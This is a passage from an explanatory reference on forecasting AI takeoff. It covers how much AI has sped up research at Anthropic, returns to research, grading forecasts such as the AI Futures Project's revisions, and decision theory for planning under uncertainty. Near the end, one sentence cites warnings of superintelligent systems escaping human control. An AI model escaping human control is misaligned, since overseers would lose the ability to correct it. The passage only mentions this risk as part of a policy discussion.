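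There is also no single correct way to divide the credit between two inputs that multiply each other. Suppose that AI and research compute each increase 2.5-fold and software progress becomes 2.5 times as fast. Without AI's help, the pace would fall to 1.5 times the original, and without the extra compute, it would fall to 1.7 times. The two losses, 1.0 and 0.8, add up to more than the whole gain of 1.5. Measuring the contributions in logarithms makes the shares add up, but that choice is a convention. And if the lab bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither.

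So METR and Tadepalli could both be right. A forecaster who asks whether Anthropic would have accelerated without AI should credit AI with the compute it caused the lab to buy. One who wants to predict a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips should leave that compute out and use the lower share. The factual dispute is about how fast research compute has grown compared with its old trend, and Anthropic could settle it by publishing one series of numbers. The company has proposed something close in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which lists the allocation of compute as one of three things labs should report, along with the share of AI research that AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents.

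### Surveys, code counts and benchmarks

The simplest way to estimate labor uplift directly is to ask the people who use AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey of technical workers that found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, compared with about 4 times among Anthropic's staff in the spring. These figures and the later informal figure of 12 come from different groups and probably different questions, so they are weak evidence of a rapid rise.

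People are poor judges of their own speed. In a METR experiment in early 2025, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Kwa attributes part of the error to inexperience with AI, but that explanation no longer applies much at Anthropic. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also criticized a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks for basic details about the fourfold figure, such as what the question was and how long people spent answering it. "Four times as productive" could mean that a day's work takes two hours, or that people finish four times as many tasks, including many they wouldn't have bothered with before.

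Counting output avoids relying on memory but creates other problems. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa estimates that if researchers used to spend half their time on code and the rest of their work has not sped up, research output rises by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of 8.

This estimate hardly depends on how well code can replace other work, because researchers change how they spend their time. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, coding would have to be 23 times as fast to explain an eightfold increase in code, since people would spend only 17 percent of their time on it. They would spend the time saved on other work, and the uplift would be 2.75. If the elasticity is 2, coding would be only 4.8 times as fast, but people would spend 83 percent of their time on it,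 and the uplift would be 2.9.

The quality of the code is a greater source of error. METR's 2025 experiment gives a rough estimate that AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same purpose. If that is right, real output rose only 4.4-fold, and the uplift is about 1.8 to 2.1 in Kwa's version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code. People also use AI to write programs they would not have written by hand, such as a tool for drawing a project's structure, and these may add little to research. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

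The share of work that AI does is an even worse measure of speed. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merges. If people spend as long checking that code as they once spent writing it, the lab saves no time. If choosing experiments is the bottleneck, even a share of 100 percent may not speed up research much. On the other hand, AI may add to research by doing a kind of work that nobody did before. A forecaster needs to know how much longer the same research would take without AI, which the share of code doesn't measure.

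Benchmarks measure ability under controlled conditions, but mostly on tasks with clear answers. In a recurring Anthropic test, each new model tries to make training code run faster. The best result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. The test covers only one kind of optimization and starts from code that leaves room for improvement, so this result does not mean that training at Anthropic became 52 times as fast.

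Benchmarks also stop measuring improvement once models score near the maximum, which makes progress look slower than it is. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic became less confident that its speed-up was below 2 because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem with public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

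The choice of scale can make steady progress look like acceleration, or hide a real acceleration. METR's time horizon treats every tenfold increase in task length as the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Steadily improving models would appear to speed up as their time horizons entered the 2 to 30 minute range and slow down as they left it.

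Scores on a combined index depend on which tests it includes. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index (AECI) contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top end of Epoch AI's index. If so, AECI is better for tracking a feedback loop in AI research but worse for tracking AI progress in general.

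### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

Doubling the pace does not make the loop self-sustaining. In the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues that already served to check Naam's estimate, each extra point on the public ECI would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. That threshold follows from a return to research of 1 (efficiency and research inputs both triple every year) and from an index that rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of growth in the natural logarithm of effective compute:

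required gain in research effort per ECI point = 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) = about 15 percent

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to raise Anthropic's research effort by 15 percent. Research effort rose fourfold over 16 points, which gives an estimated gain of only about 9 percent per point.

Cunningham and colleagues also list Epoch AI's estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, but do not use it in this calculation. The recalculation with that figure is this reference's own. Research inputs still triple every year, so the return to research rises to about 2.1, and the threshold becomes:

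1 ÷ (2.1 × 6.5) = about 7 percent

An estimated gain of 9 percent is now enough, so the conclusion is reversed. The table also includes a lower estimate of the gain, which assumes that the fourfold figure applies only to labor and that labor has a weight of one third.

| Growth in efficiency | Threshold per ECI point | Strength of loop at 9 percent per point | Strength of loop at 3 percent per point |
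|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 15% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 10-fold a year | 7% | 1.2 | 0.39 |

Only one of the four combinations is above 1, the one that uses the most favorable value of each input. The tenfold figure also fits poorly with the rest of the calculation. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a slope of 6.5 implies that the index rises about 24 points a year when efficiency grows tenfold a year, and about 16 when it grows threefold. But the index took more than a year to rise the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Perhaps efficiency grows more slowly than tenfold a year, or gains from data and post-training add fewer points than an equal gain in compute would. In either case, the threshold is higher than 7 percent.

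Another way to estimate the gain per ECI point also gives a low figure. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the gain equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3 that measures how far a more capable model can replace more copies. If that share is 10 percent, each point adds 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort. For each point to add 9 percent, the share would have to be between 29 and 58 percent. They think the share is probably still low compared with spending on people and experiments.

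The strongest reason to expect a higher value is that 9 percent is an average. If AI added nothing to research over the first 8 of the 16 points and raised effort fourfold over the last 8, the recent gain would be 17 percent per point, above even the higher threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain to be rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Forecasters should therefore recalculate the gain for each new model, and ask staff about the new model and its predecessor at the same time so that the answers are comparable.

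### Why a speed-up does not reveal r

The initial speed-up in AI progress depends on how much research effort has increased and on λ. The returns to AI research, r, depend on λ and on how fast ideas get harder to find, which only becomes visible later. A doubling of progress therefore doesn't by itself show that r is high.

Suppose that algorithms normally triple in efficiency every year and λ is 1. Suddenly doubling research effort then doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, whatever r is. If the pace stays doubled for a year, efficiency grows ninefold instead of threefold. Sustaining that pace requires an additional factor of 3^(1/r) in research effort, because the extra threefold gain makes further progress harder.

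| r | Effort needed at the start | Effort needed after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the old trend | 18 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 6 times |
| 2 | 2 times | 3.5 times |

The three cases look identical at the start, and a forecaster who sees only the doubled pace still can't tell them apart a year later. To do that, the forecaster has to know how much research effort grew during that year, including the AI labor and experiment compute that labs don't report.

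The same arithmetic affects the last step of Cotra's estimate. If labor and compute matter equally and compute stays on trend, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes a labor uplift of 4 at the start. Six months later, the required uplift is 12 if r is 1 and about 7 if r is 2. Cotra's figure of 10 lies between these, so it depends on a guess about r, and using it as evidence about r would be circular.

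The usual shortcut for estimating r, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of inputs, is especially misleading now because an analyst who leaves AI labor out of the inputs will mistake a larger workforce for better returns. If efficiency grows ninefold in a year while human staff and chips triple, r appears to be 2 when only staff and chips are counted. But if AI labor had raised total effort sixfold relative to the old trend by the end of that year, as in the middle row of the table, the true value would be 1.

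The past year at Anthropic could still become the best evidence yet on r, because research effort and progress have both departed from their old trends. Estimating r from that year would require time series for AI labor, experiment compute and algorithmic efficiency over the same months. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted them.

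## Scoring and revising takeoff forecasts

Takeoff will happen at most once. If a forecaster gives an 18 percent chance to ten years of progress within a single year, neither outcome can show that 18 percent was wrong. Weather forecasters' probabilities can be checked over many days, since it should rain on about 18 of every 100 days to which they give an 18 percent chance of rain. Takeoff forecasters can make their accuracy partly checkable by also publishing predictions that come due earlier, such as next year's benchmark scores or how much AI will be speeding up research by a given month.

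### What early predictions can test

A common way to grade such predictions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 4 percent scores 0.0016 if the event doesn't happen and 0.92 if it does, while one who says 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. Over many predictions, forecasters get better average scores if they are confident only when they are usually right.

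Forecasts must be specific to be graded. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes the company had defined it more precisely and also predicted the steps along the way.

Forecasters can also check a model's inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes how John Crox did this in 2025 for Davidson's takeoff model, using Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Such a check can catch a wrong growth rate but can't show whether the model's equations are right.

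A good record on early predictions is weak evidence that a model will forecast takeoff well. While people still do most of the important research, a model with an r of 0.8 and one with an r of 2 can predict nearly the same benchmark scores. Their predictions diverge once AI does most of the work, which is the period the forecast is about. Errors in early predictions also tend to be correlated. If AI progress speeds up, forecasts of time horizons, mathematics scores and revenue will all be too low, so ten misses may provide little more evidence than one.

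### Five forecasts in nineteen months

The AI Futures Project has the most detailed public record of takeoff forecasts. The table shows its median dates for automating all or part of AI research. A superhuman coder is a slightly stronger version of the Automated Coder. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a later milestone, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

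| Forecast | Milestone | Median date | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027–2028 (model), 2030 (Lifland) | first version |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 (Kokotajlo), 2032 (Lifland) | less speed-up from partial automation |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2030 (Lifland) | new methods based on coding speed and revenue |
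| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 (all authors) | METR's estimate of acceleration |

The first row needs some care. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a takeoff during 2027, which they considered the most likely single year, but they gave it less than an even chance of happening by then. Their medians were somewhat later, because the median falls after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

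In December 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed its forecast for full automation of coding back by three to five years. The revision came more from a change to the model's equations, in which partial automation now sped up research less, than from new evidence about AI. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that he didn't trust the model very much on timelines and trusted it even less on takeoff speed.

Events prompted the next revision, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one (at 80 percent reliability). The median dates for AI that surpasses top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved about a year and a half earlier.

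By August, the forecasters wanted to depend less on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coders 2 times as fast as they would be without it, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. He also estimated that the gain, meaning this multiple minus 1, doubled every five months. Rising from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so this method predicts an Automated Coder in May 2028. A third method extrapolated AI companies' revenue.

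The three methods gave similar dates when the authors ran each through the full model, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement deserved less weight than he gave it, because the same people supplied the inputs for all three methods, including guesses about what speed-up, revenue or time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder.

The August version also gave very fast takeoffs a lower probability, because it accounted for a lab having to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms. The forecasters had now lowered their estimates of acceleration twice in nine months, once for the period before full automation and once for takeoff itself, but the next piece of evidence supported higher estimates.

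### A result the model called unlikely

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's report on Anthropic to calculate that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its past rate. In August, even under the model's fastest distribution, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, the chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November was less than 4 percent. The chance was lower with the other authors' inputs.

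In August, Kokotajlo had cited a private estimate by Greenblatt that was also 1.7, but for labor uplift. Greenblatt's formula for software progress gives labor a weight of 0.55, so with compute unchanged, that uplift would make algorithms improve about 34 percent faster. Since algorithms supply a little under half of the growth in effective compute, overall progress would be only about 15 percent faster. Greenblatt's estimate therefore differs greatly from METR's, even though both numbers are 1.7.

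The unlikely event may not have happened. If AI caused 80 percent of the speed-up, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace means that AI alone made progress 1.24 to 2.6 times as fast. If extra research compute contributed as much as Tadepalli argues, AI alone made progress about 1.4 times as fast.

### Keeping only the runs that fit

Lifland and colleagues then used METR's estimate to update the model. They left the equations and input distributions unchanged but kept only the simulated runs in which AI's contribution matched the estimate for November. The forecast comes from what happens next in those runs. The August figures imply that fewer than 4% of runs using Kokotajlo's inputs would ever have reached 1.7.

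In these runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of reaching that milestone before 2029. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to show an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the median date moved later. Growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but most runs that matched only the November figure were growing even faster. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much AI contributed in May, which nobody measured as thoroughly as METR measured its contribution in the autumn.

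Filtering is a sound way to learn from data if the model is roughly right. It changes the weight of each simulated future but can't add one that the model never produced. In the median surviving run, AI's research taste matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026. That may be true, but it fits poorly with METR's finding about how little AI can yet do alone on the most important parts of training. If Anthropic reached 1.7 mainly in some way the model leaves out, the filter will still select runs in which AI has excellent research taste, and takeoff comes early in those runs.

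Matching a single number also treats METR's estimate as firmer than METR does. A better method would give each run a weight according to how likely METR would have been to report what it did if that run were true. Runs with an acceleration of 1.4 would then count for something. This approach has an awkward consequence, however. Suppose METR's method produces an estimate of at least 1.7 in 60 percent of cases where the truth is that high, and in 10 percent of cases where it isn't. On the model's 4 percent, the chance of seeing such an estimate was:

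0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1 = 12 percent

Only a fifth of that 12 percent comes from cases where the true figure is at least 1.7, so a forecaster who fully trusted the August model would have concluded that METR's estimate was probably too high. Lifland and colleagues reasonably trusted METR over their own model, but doing so weakens the case for relying on that model to forecast what comes next.

A variant by the forum user ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much one structural assumption can change a forecast. It separates two kinds of research taste: knowing which small-scale results will hold up in large training runs, and knowing whether better test results reflect real value. AI surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks in June 2027 if both improve at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes, but in February 2029 if the second improves one sixth as fast. Ronbodkin expects the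 second skill to lag because it is hard to measure and therefore hard to train. Forecasters can't determine how fast that skill will improve by measuring how much AI speeds up research today.

Besides using the filtered model, the authors extrapolated research taste, staff reports of labor uplift and Anthropic's data on how much of its research it has automated. Most of these simpler methods put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in the second half of 2027, and the one based on staff reports gave mid-2028. Like the filtered model, these methods depend largely on data from one company.

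### Why the forecast was too slow

Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the inputs and the equations, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. The first of their leading candidates for a fault is how the model handles coding by AI that is close to an Automated Coder. This is plausible, because the estimate of acceleration for the period when AI is near that level was lowered in the December 2025 version.

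The inputs may also have been too low. In August, Kokotajlo set the current speed-up in coding at 2, although Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4 in April. He had reason to discount the survey, since a METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2. But if labor uplift at Anthropic is now about 10, as Cotra estimates, he probably discounted it too much. Cotra's estimate also comes from METR's report, so it doesn't independently confirm the report.

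Some of the model's inputs were out of date. Brendan Halstead, another of its authors, noted in the AI Futures Project's August update that its projections of computing power and other resources came from the previous December. He had since come to expect more investment, and he thought the projections might miss unusually fast progress in pretraining during 2026. Better data might have made the November result less surprising, though probably not by much if METR is right about training compute.

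Greenblatt seems to have made a related mistake. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (August 2025) expected that automation might start to speed up AI research substantially once models could do month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability, about four years later. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* forecast that the pace of research would double around early 2028, when models would have time horizons of about six months. If METR is right, research accelerated well before models could work that long.

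In 2026, Greenblatt revised his view in this direction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that he now thinks AI is further along, becomes useful at a lower level of ability, and will progress faster that year than he had thought. He had expected time horizons on large programming tasks with easily checked results to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thinks they are around 20 times as long. An AI with this profile could greatly speed up the easily checked parts of research while its average time horizon was still short.

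### How other forecasters did

In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked forecasters directly about acceleration. The participants were 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters.

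When METR asked them to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5 and 18 percent. So the superforecasters had mostly doubted that AI would become so capable, and disagreed much less with the experts about what would follow. The two groups still disagreed widely about the consequences for society. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent.

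Nobody can score the pilot yet, because the last possible two-year period covers 2027 and 2028. If progress runs at twice the old pace in 2027, it will have to run at four times the old pace in 2028 to average threefold. METR's twofold figure uses a different measure and a later baseline, and covers only one company. It makes threefold acceleration look more likely than it did in 2025, but it doesn't show that 8 percent was a bad forecast. The medians are also fragile, because there were 18 participants and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude.

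On questions that have resolved, forecasters have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own. He had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent in September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, concluded that her January forecast was much too conservative. She had given a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon on software tasks at the end of 2026. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, though the 95 percent interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

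Greenblatt has also erred in the other direction. He had thought there were good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of 8 hours by August, but progress was only somewhat faster than before.

*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred, at least on average. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what happened and found that progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75 percent, and the August update gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. The results varied widely. On a test of fixing real software bugs, the best score rose from 72 to 74.5 percent by mid-2025, while the scenario had predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario's prediction.

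In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo also listed AI's contribution to software research as behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping at the start of 2025. In November, the project calculated that AI's acceleration of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. These grades cover somewhat different quantities, and both depend on uncertain estimates. Even so, readers could learn little about the measure most relevant to takeoff from an average across revenue, benchmarks and company valuations.

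Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives *AI 2027* a much worse grade. He finds that the scenario's time horizons are more than 110 times as long as the tasks that AI completes with 80 percent reliability inside OpenAI and Google. This gap is a good reason not to treat a benchmark time horizon as a description of ordinary work. It is weaker evidence against fast takeoff, because AI at Anthropic seems to have sped up research without being able to work alone for very long.

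### Ordinary news or distributions that were too narrow

Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts within a week of METR's report. This may be ordinary updating, since the report was strong new evidence and a sound forecaster should sometimes revise a lot. Events with a 4 percent chance also happen about once in 25 tries, and the 4 percent came from the model, which the forecasters had never trusted completely.

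Alternatively, the August distributions may have given too little weight to fast acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) leans toward this view in *Quickly, There's No Time*, arguing that many people were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. He still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are now overreacting.

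The authors' adjustments for error in August support this reading. Halstead found the model too confident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent. Lifland also moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes. His 80 percent interval ran from June 2027, two and a half years before his median, to October 2070, almost 41 years after it. Nearly all of the interval's width was therefore on the late side.

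The direction of the revisions is a weaker sign. If forecasters can predict that they will soon move their dates earlier, they should move them now. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier three times in a row in 2026. But if each revision were equally likely to go either way, three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time.

A single surprise is limited evidence for choosing between the two explanations. Suppose that events to which the model gives 4 percent happen 4 percent of the time if its distributions are sound and 20 percent of the time if they are too narrow. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should then put the chance that the distributions are too narrow at 20 ÷ (20 + 4), or 83 percent. This assumes that nobody picked out the surprise after the fact. If it was picked from 20 independent predictions of this kind, the chance is only 64 percent,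 because at least one such surprise would occur 56 percent of the time with sound distributions and 99 percent of the time with narrow ones. The right figure is probably closer to 83 percent, because AI's effect on the pace of research is the main thing the model predicts. But the 20 percent rate is invented, and any doubt about METR's estimate would lower the result.

A series of comparable forecasts would be better evidence. The project could publish an 80 percent interval for AI-attributable acceleration every quarter and let an outside group measure the result. If the intervals were well calibrated, there would be about a 6 percent chance that four or more of the eight results over two years fell outside them. If the intervals were so narrow that each had only a 50 percent chance of containing the result, that probability would be 64 percent. The test would be less decisive than these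 figures suggest because results in neighboring quarters would resemble each other. It would also require labs to share data they now redact.

Whether takeoff happens would be only limited evidence about whose forecasts are better. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, an economist of AI progress, gives about a 20 percent chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 percent. If Kokotajlo's figure is 55 percent, the result will favor his forecast by a factor of 2.75 if the explosion happens and Erdil's by a factor of 1.8 if it doesn't. Their predictions for 2027 may therefore be almost as informative, and they can be checked sooner. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots that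 fold laundry at roughly human speed.

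## Judging whether the probabilities deserve to be used

A government that has to prepare for takeoff can't wait until 2029 to learn whether Erdil's or Kokotajlo's probability of an intelligence explosion was better. It could adopt one of them, average them, or decide that neither is reliable enough to act on. Economists and philosophers have argued for a century about whether that last choice makes sense.

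### The case for always having a number

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, proposed in 1926 to measure a belief by the bets a person would accept. Someone who would pay at most $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if takeoff is fast has a 30 percent degree of belief in a fast takeoff. People whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can lose money whatever happens. If the same person would also pay $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if takeoff is slow, a bookmaker could sell them both tickets for $110 and pay back only $100.

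In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage listed conditions that he thought reasonable preferences between actions should meet. He proved that anyone whose preferences meet them chooses as if they had a single probability for every event and picked the action with the best average result. The most disputed condition is the sure-thing principle: if two actions have the same result in some circumstance, that circumstance shouldn't affect the choice between them.

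On the Bayesian view, planners who decline to state a probability still have one. Suppose a precaution costs $1.5 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage in a fast takeoff. On average, it saves more than it costs if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 15 percent. A ministry that calls the chance unknowable and doesn't buy the precaution has acted as if the chance were below 15 percent, but nobody can question that figure because the ministry never stated it.

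That is a good argument against using uncertainty as an excuse, but it doesn't show that the probability can be trusted. Two planners can meet all of Savage's conditions even if one says 2 percent and the other says 90 percent.

### Reasons to treat some uncertainties differently

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for cases where people can work out the odds, either from the setup, as with dice, or from records of many similar cases, as fire insurers do. He called the rest "uncertainty" and thought it included most business decisions, because each is too unlike the others. He thought people facing uncertainty still form an estimate and then judge how far to trust it, but a single probability gives only the estimate.

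John Maynard Keynes described something similar in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), where he called the amount of evidence behind a probability its weight. Suppose a forecaster puts r at about 1 based on a few thin datasets, and still puts it at about 1 after a lab publishes five years of records. The central estimate hasn't changed, but it has far more weight. In 1937 Keynes listed matters for which he saw no basis for calculating a probability, including a European war and the obsolescence of a new invention. He also conceded a good deal to the Bayesians by adding that the need to act makes people behave as if they had done the calculation anyway.

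The economist Daniel Ellsberg challenged Savage's conditions in 1961. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. But if yellow also wins on both bets, many of the same people prefer black. The first choice suggests that they expect fewer than 30 black balls and the second suggests more than 30, so no single probability fits both. The choices also break the sure-thing principle, because yellow pays the same whichever bet they take. Ellsberg found that some people kept to these choices even after thinking the conflict over.

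The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied that a fair coin removes the problem. Someone who bets on black after heads and on yellow after tails has exactly a one in three chance of winning, the same as a bet on red. This works because the two colors are interchangeable and the prizes are equal. A ministry can't use a coin toss this way to choose between preparing for a fast takeoff and preparing for a slow one, because the two mistakes would do very different amounts of harm.

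### A set of probabilities instead of one

Consistent with Ellsberg's view, imprecise probability replaces the single number with a set of probabilities. The statistician Peter Walley, who developed the theory in the 1990s, interpreted the ends of the set as betting prices. A person whose set runs from 5 to 60 percent would buy the $100 ticket for $5 or less, sell it for $60 or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between.

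Bayesians object that the ends of the set are as hard to justify as a single number. A set can also be too wide for evidence to narrow. If it includes every probability between 0 and 100 percent, it will still include all of them after any amount of ordinary evidence.

When the range of probabilities is narrower, people can come to agree on what to do without agreeing on the odds. Suppose some new evidence is four times as likely if a fast takeoff is coming as if it isn't. A range of 5 to 60 percent then becomes 17 to 86 percent. The range is wider, but everyone would now take the precaution because even the lowest probability is high enough to justify it.

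Deep-uncertainty analysts such as Lempert and colleagues instead ask which plans do tolerably well in many different models, and look for the conditions under which a plan fails. They often compare plans by regret, the amount by which a plan falls short of the best plan for the future that occurs.

### The same precaution under each approach

Suppose that estimates of the chance of a fast takeoff from credible models range from 5 to 60 percent, and that the precaution is worth taking only if the chance is at least 15 percent. Some of the estimates would then justify the precaution and others would not.

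A Bayesian averages the models' probabilities, weighting each model by how likely it is to be right. With only the two extreme models, the average exceeds 15 percent when the higher one gets more than 18 percent of the weight. Equal weights give 32.5 percent, so the Bayesian buys. If the ministry could learn which model was right before choosing, it would save $500 million on average, so it should pay up to that much for research that would settle the question.

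Users of imprecise probability also need a rule for making decisions, and the proposed rules conflict. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed judging each option by its average result under the least favorable probability in the set. Doing nothing then has an average loss of $6 billion, so their rule favors buying the precaution. Another economist, Truman Bewley, proposed leaving the current course only for an option that is better under every probability in the set. The precaution loses money on average if the probability is 5 percent, so under Bewley's rule one would not buy it. A further weakness of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is that the most alarming model determines the decision, so the dispute becomes which models are credible.

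Deep-uncertainty analysts would look for a third plan. Say the ministry can spend $300 million on preparations now and another $1.3 billion only if a warning sign appears. Assume the sign appears in time in 80 percent of fast takeoffs and as a false alarm in 20 percent of slow ones. The table shows the average cost of each plan, including damage, in billions of dollars.

| Plan | 5% chance of fast takeoff | 15% | 32.5% | 60% |
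|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.25 | 6.00 |
| Buy the precaution now | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Prepare and wait for the sign | 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.46 | 2.23 |

Preparing and waiting is the cheapest plan if the chance is between 8 and 34 percent. At worst, it costs $730 million more than the best plan, compared with $1 billion more for buying now and $4.5 billion more for doing nothing. The Bayesian with equal weights also narrowly prefers it. In this example, finding a third plan is worth more than settling which theory of probability is right, but the plan's advantage depends on how reliable the warning sign is.

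### How deep the uncertainty about takeoff is

Lempert and colleagues call uncertainty deep if the parties to a decision can't agree on the model, the probabilities of its inputs, or the value of the outcomes.

Nearly all forecasters start from Jones's equation, so they agree on much of the model. They disagree about what to add to it, such as AI revenue or a requirement that experiments grow with the largest models.

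The inputs are less certain, since estimates of r for AI fall on both sides of 1 and estimates of σ range from zero to 2.6. Labs would reduce some of this uncertainty by measuring and publishing more, but the rest concerns conditions that have never existed.

| Quantity | What measurement could settle | What nobody has observed |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to AI research (r) | its recent value, from labs' records of labor, compute and efficiency | its value after many more doublings of efficiency |
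| Substitution between labor and compute (σ) | its value with up to perhaps a hundred times the labor | its value with ten thousand times the labor |
| Initial speed-up | how much today's AI helps | what happens when people do none of the work |
| Limits of software | very little | how far a machine can surpass the brain at learning |

It makes sense for a planner to pay for measurements of the first kind and perhaps to delay a decision until they arrive. Evidence about the second kind won't arrive until the takeoff itself, so it makes less sense to wait for it.

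Some parties also disagree about values. Chan and colleagues warn of AI-enabled pandemics, of superintelligent systems that escape human control, and of leads so large that even the prospect of one could start a conflict. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants AI companies to slow down but considers a halt undesirable, partly because of what AI could do for medicine and science. People who agree on every probability could still disagree about how to weigh a delayed cure against a small chance of catastrophe.

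The damage estimate can affect the decision more than the choice of model does. The 15 percent threshold in the example assumed $10 billion in damage. If the estimate is $100 billion, the precaution is worth buying at any probability above 1.5 percent, and every credible model gives a higher one. If the estimate is $2.5 billion, the threshold is 60 percent, and no model gives a probability above that. In both cases, the disagreement about takeoff speed doesn't affect the decision.

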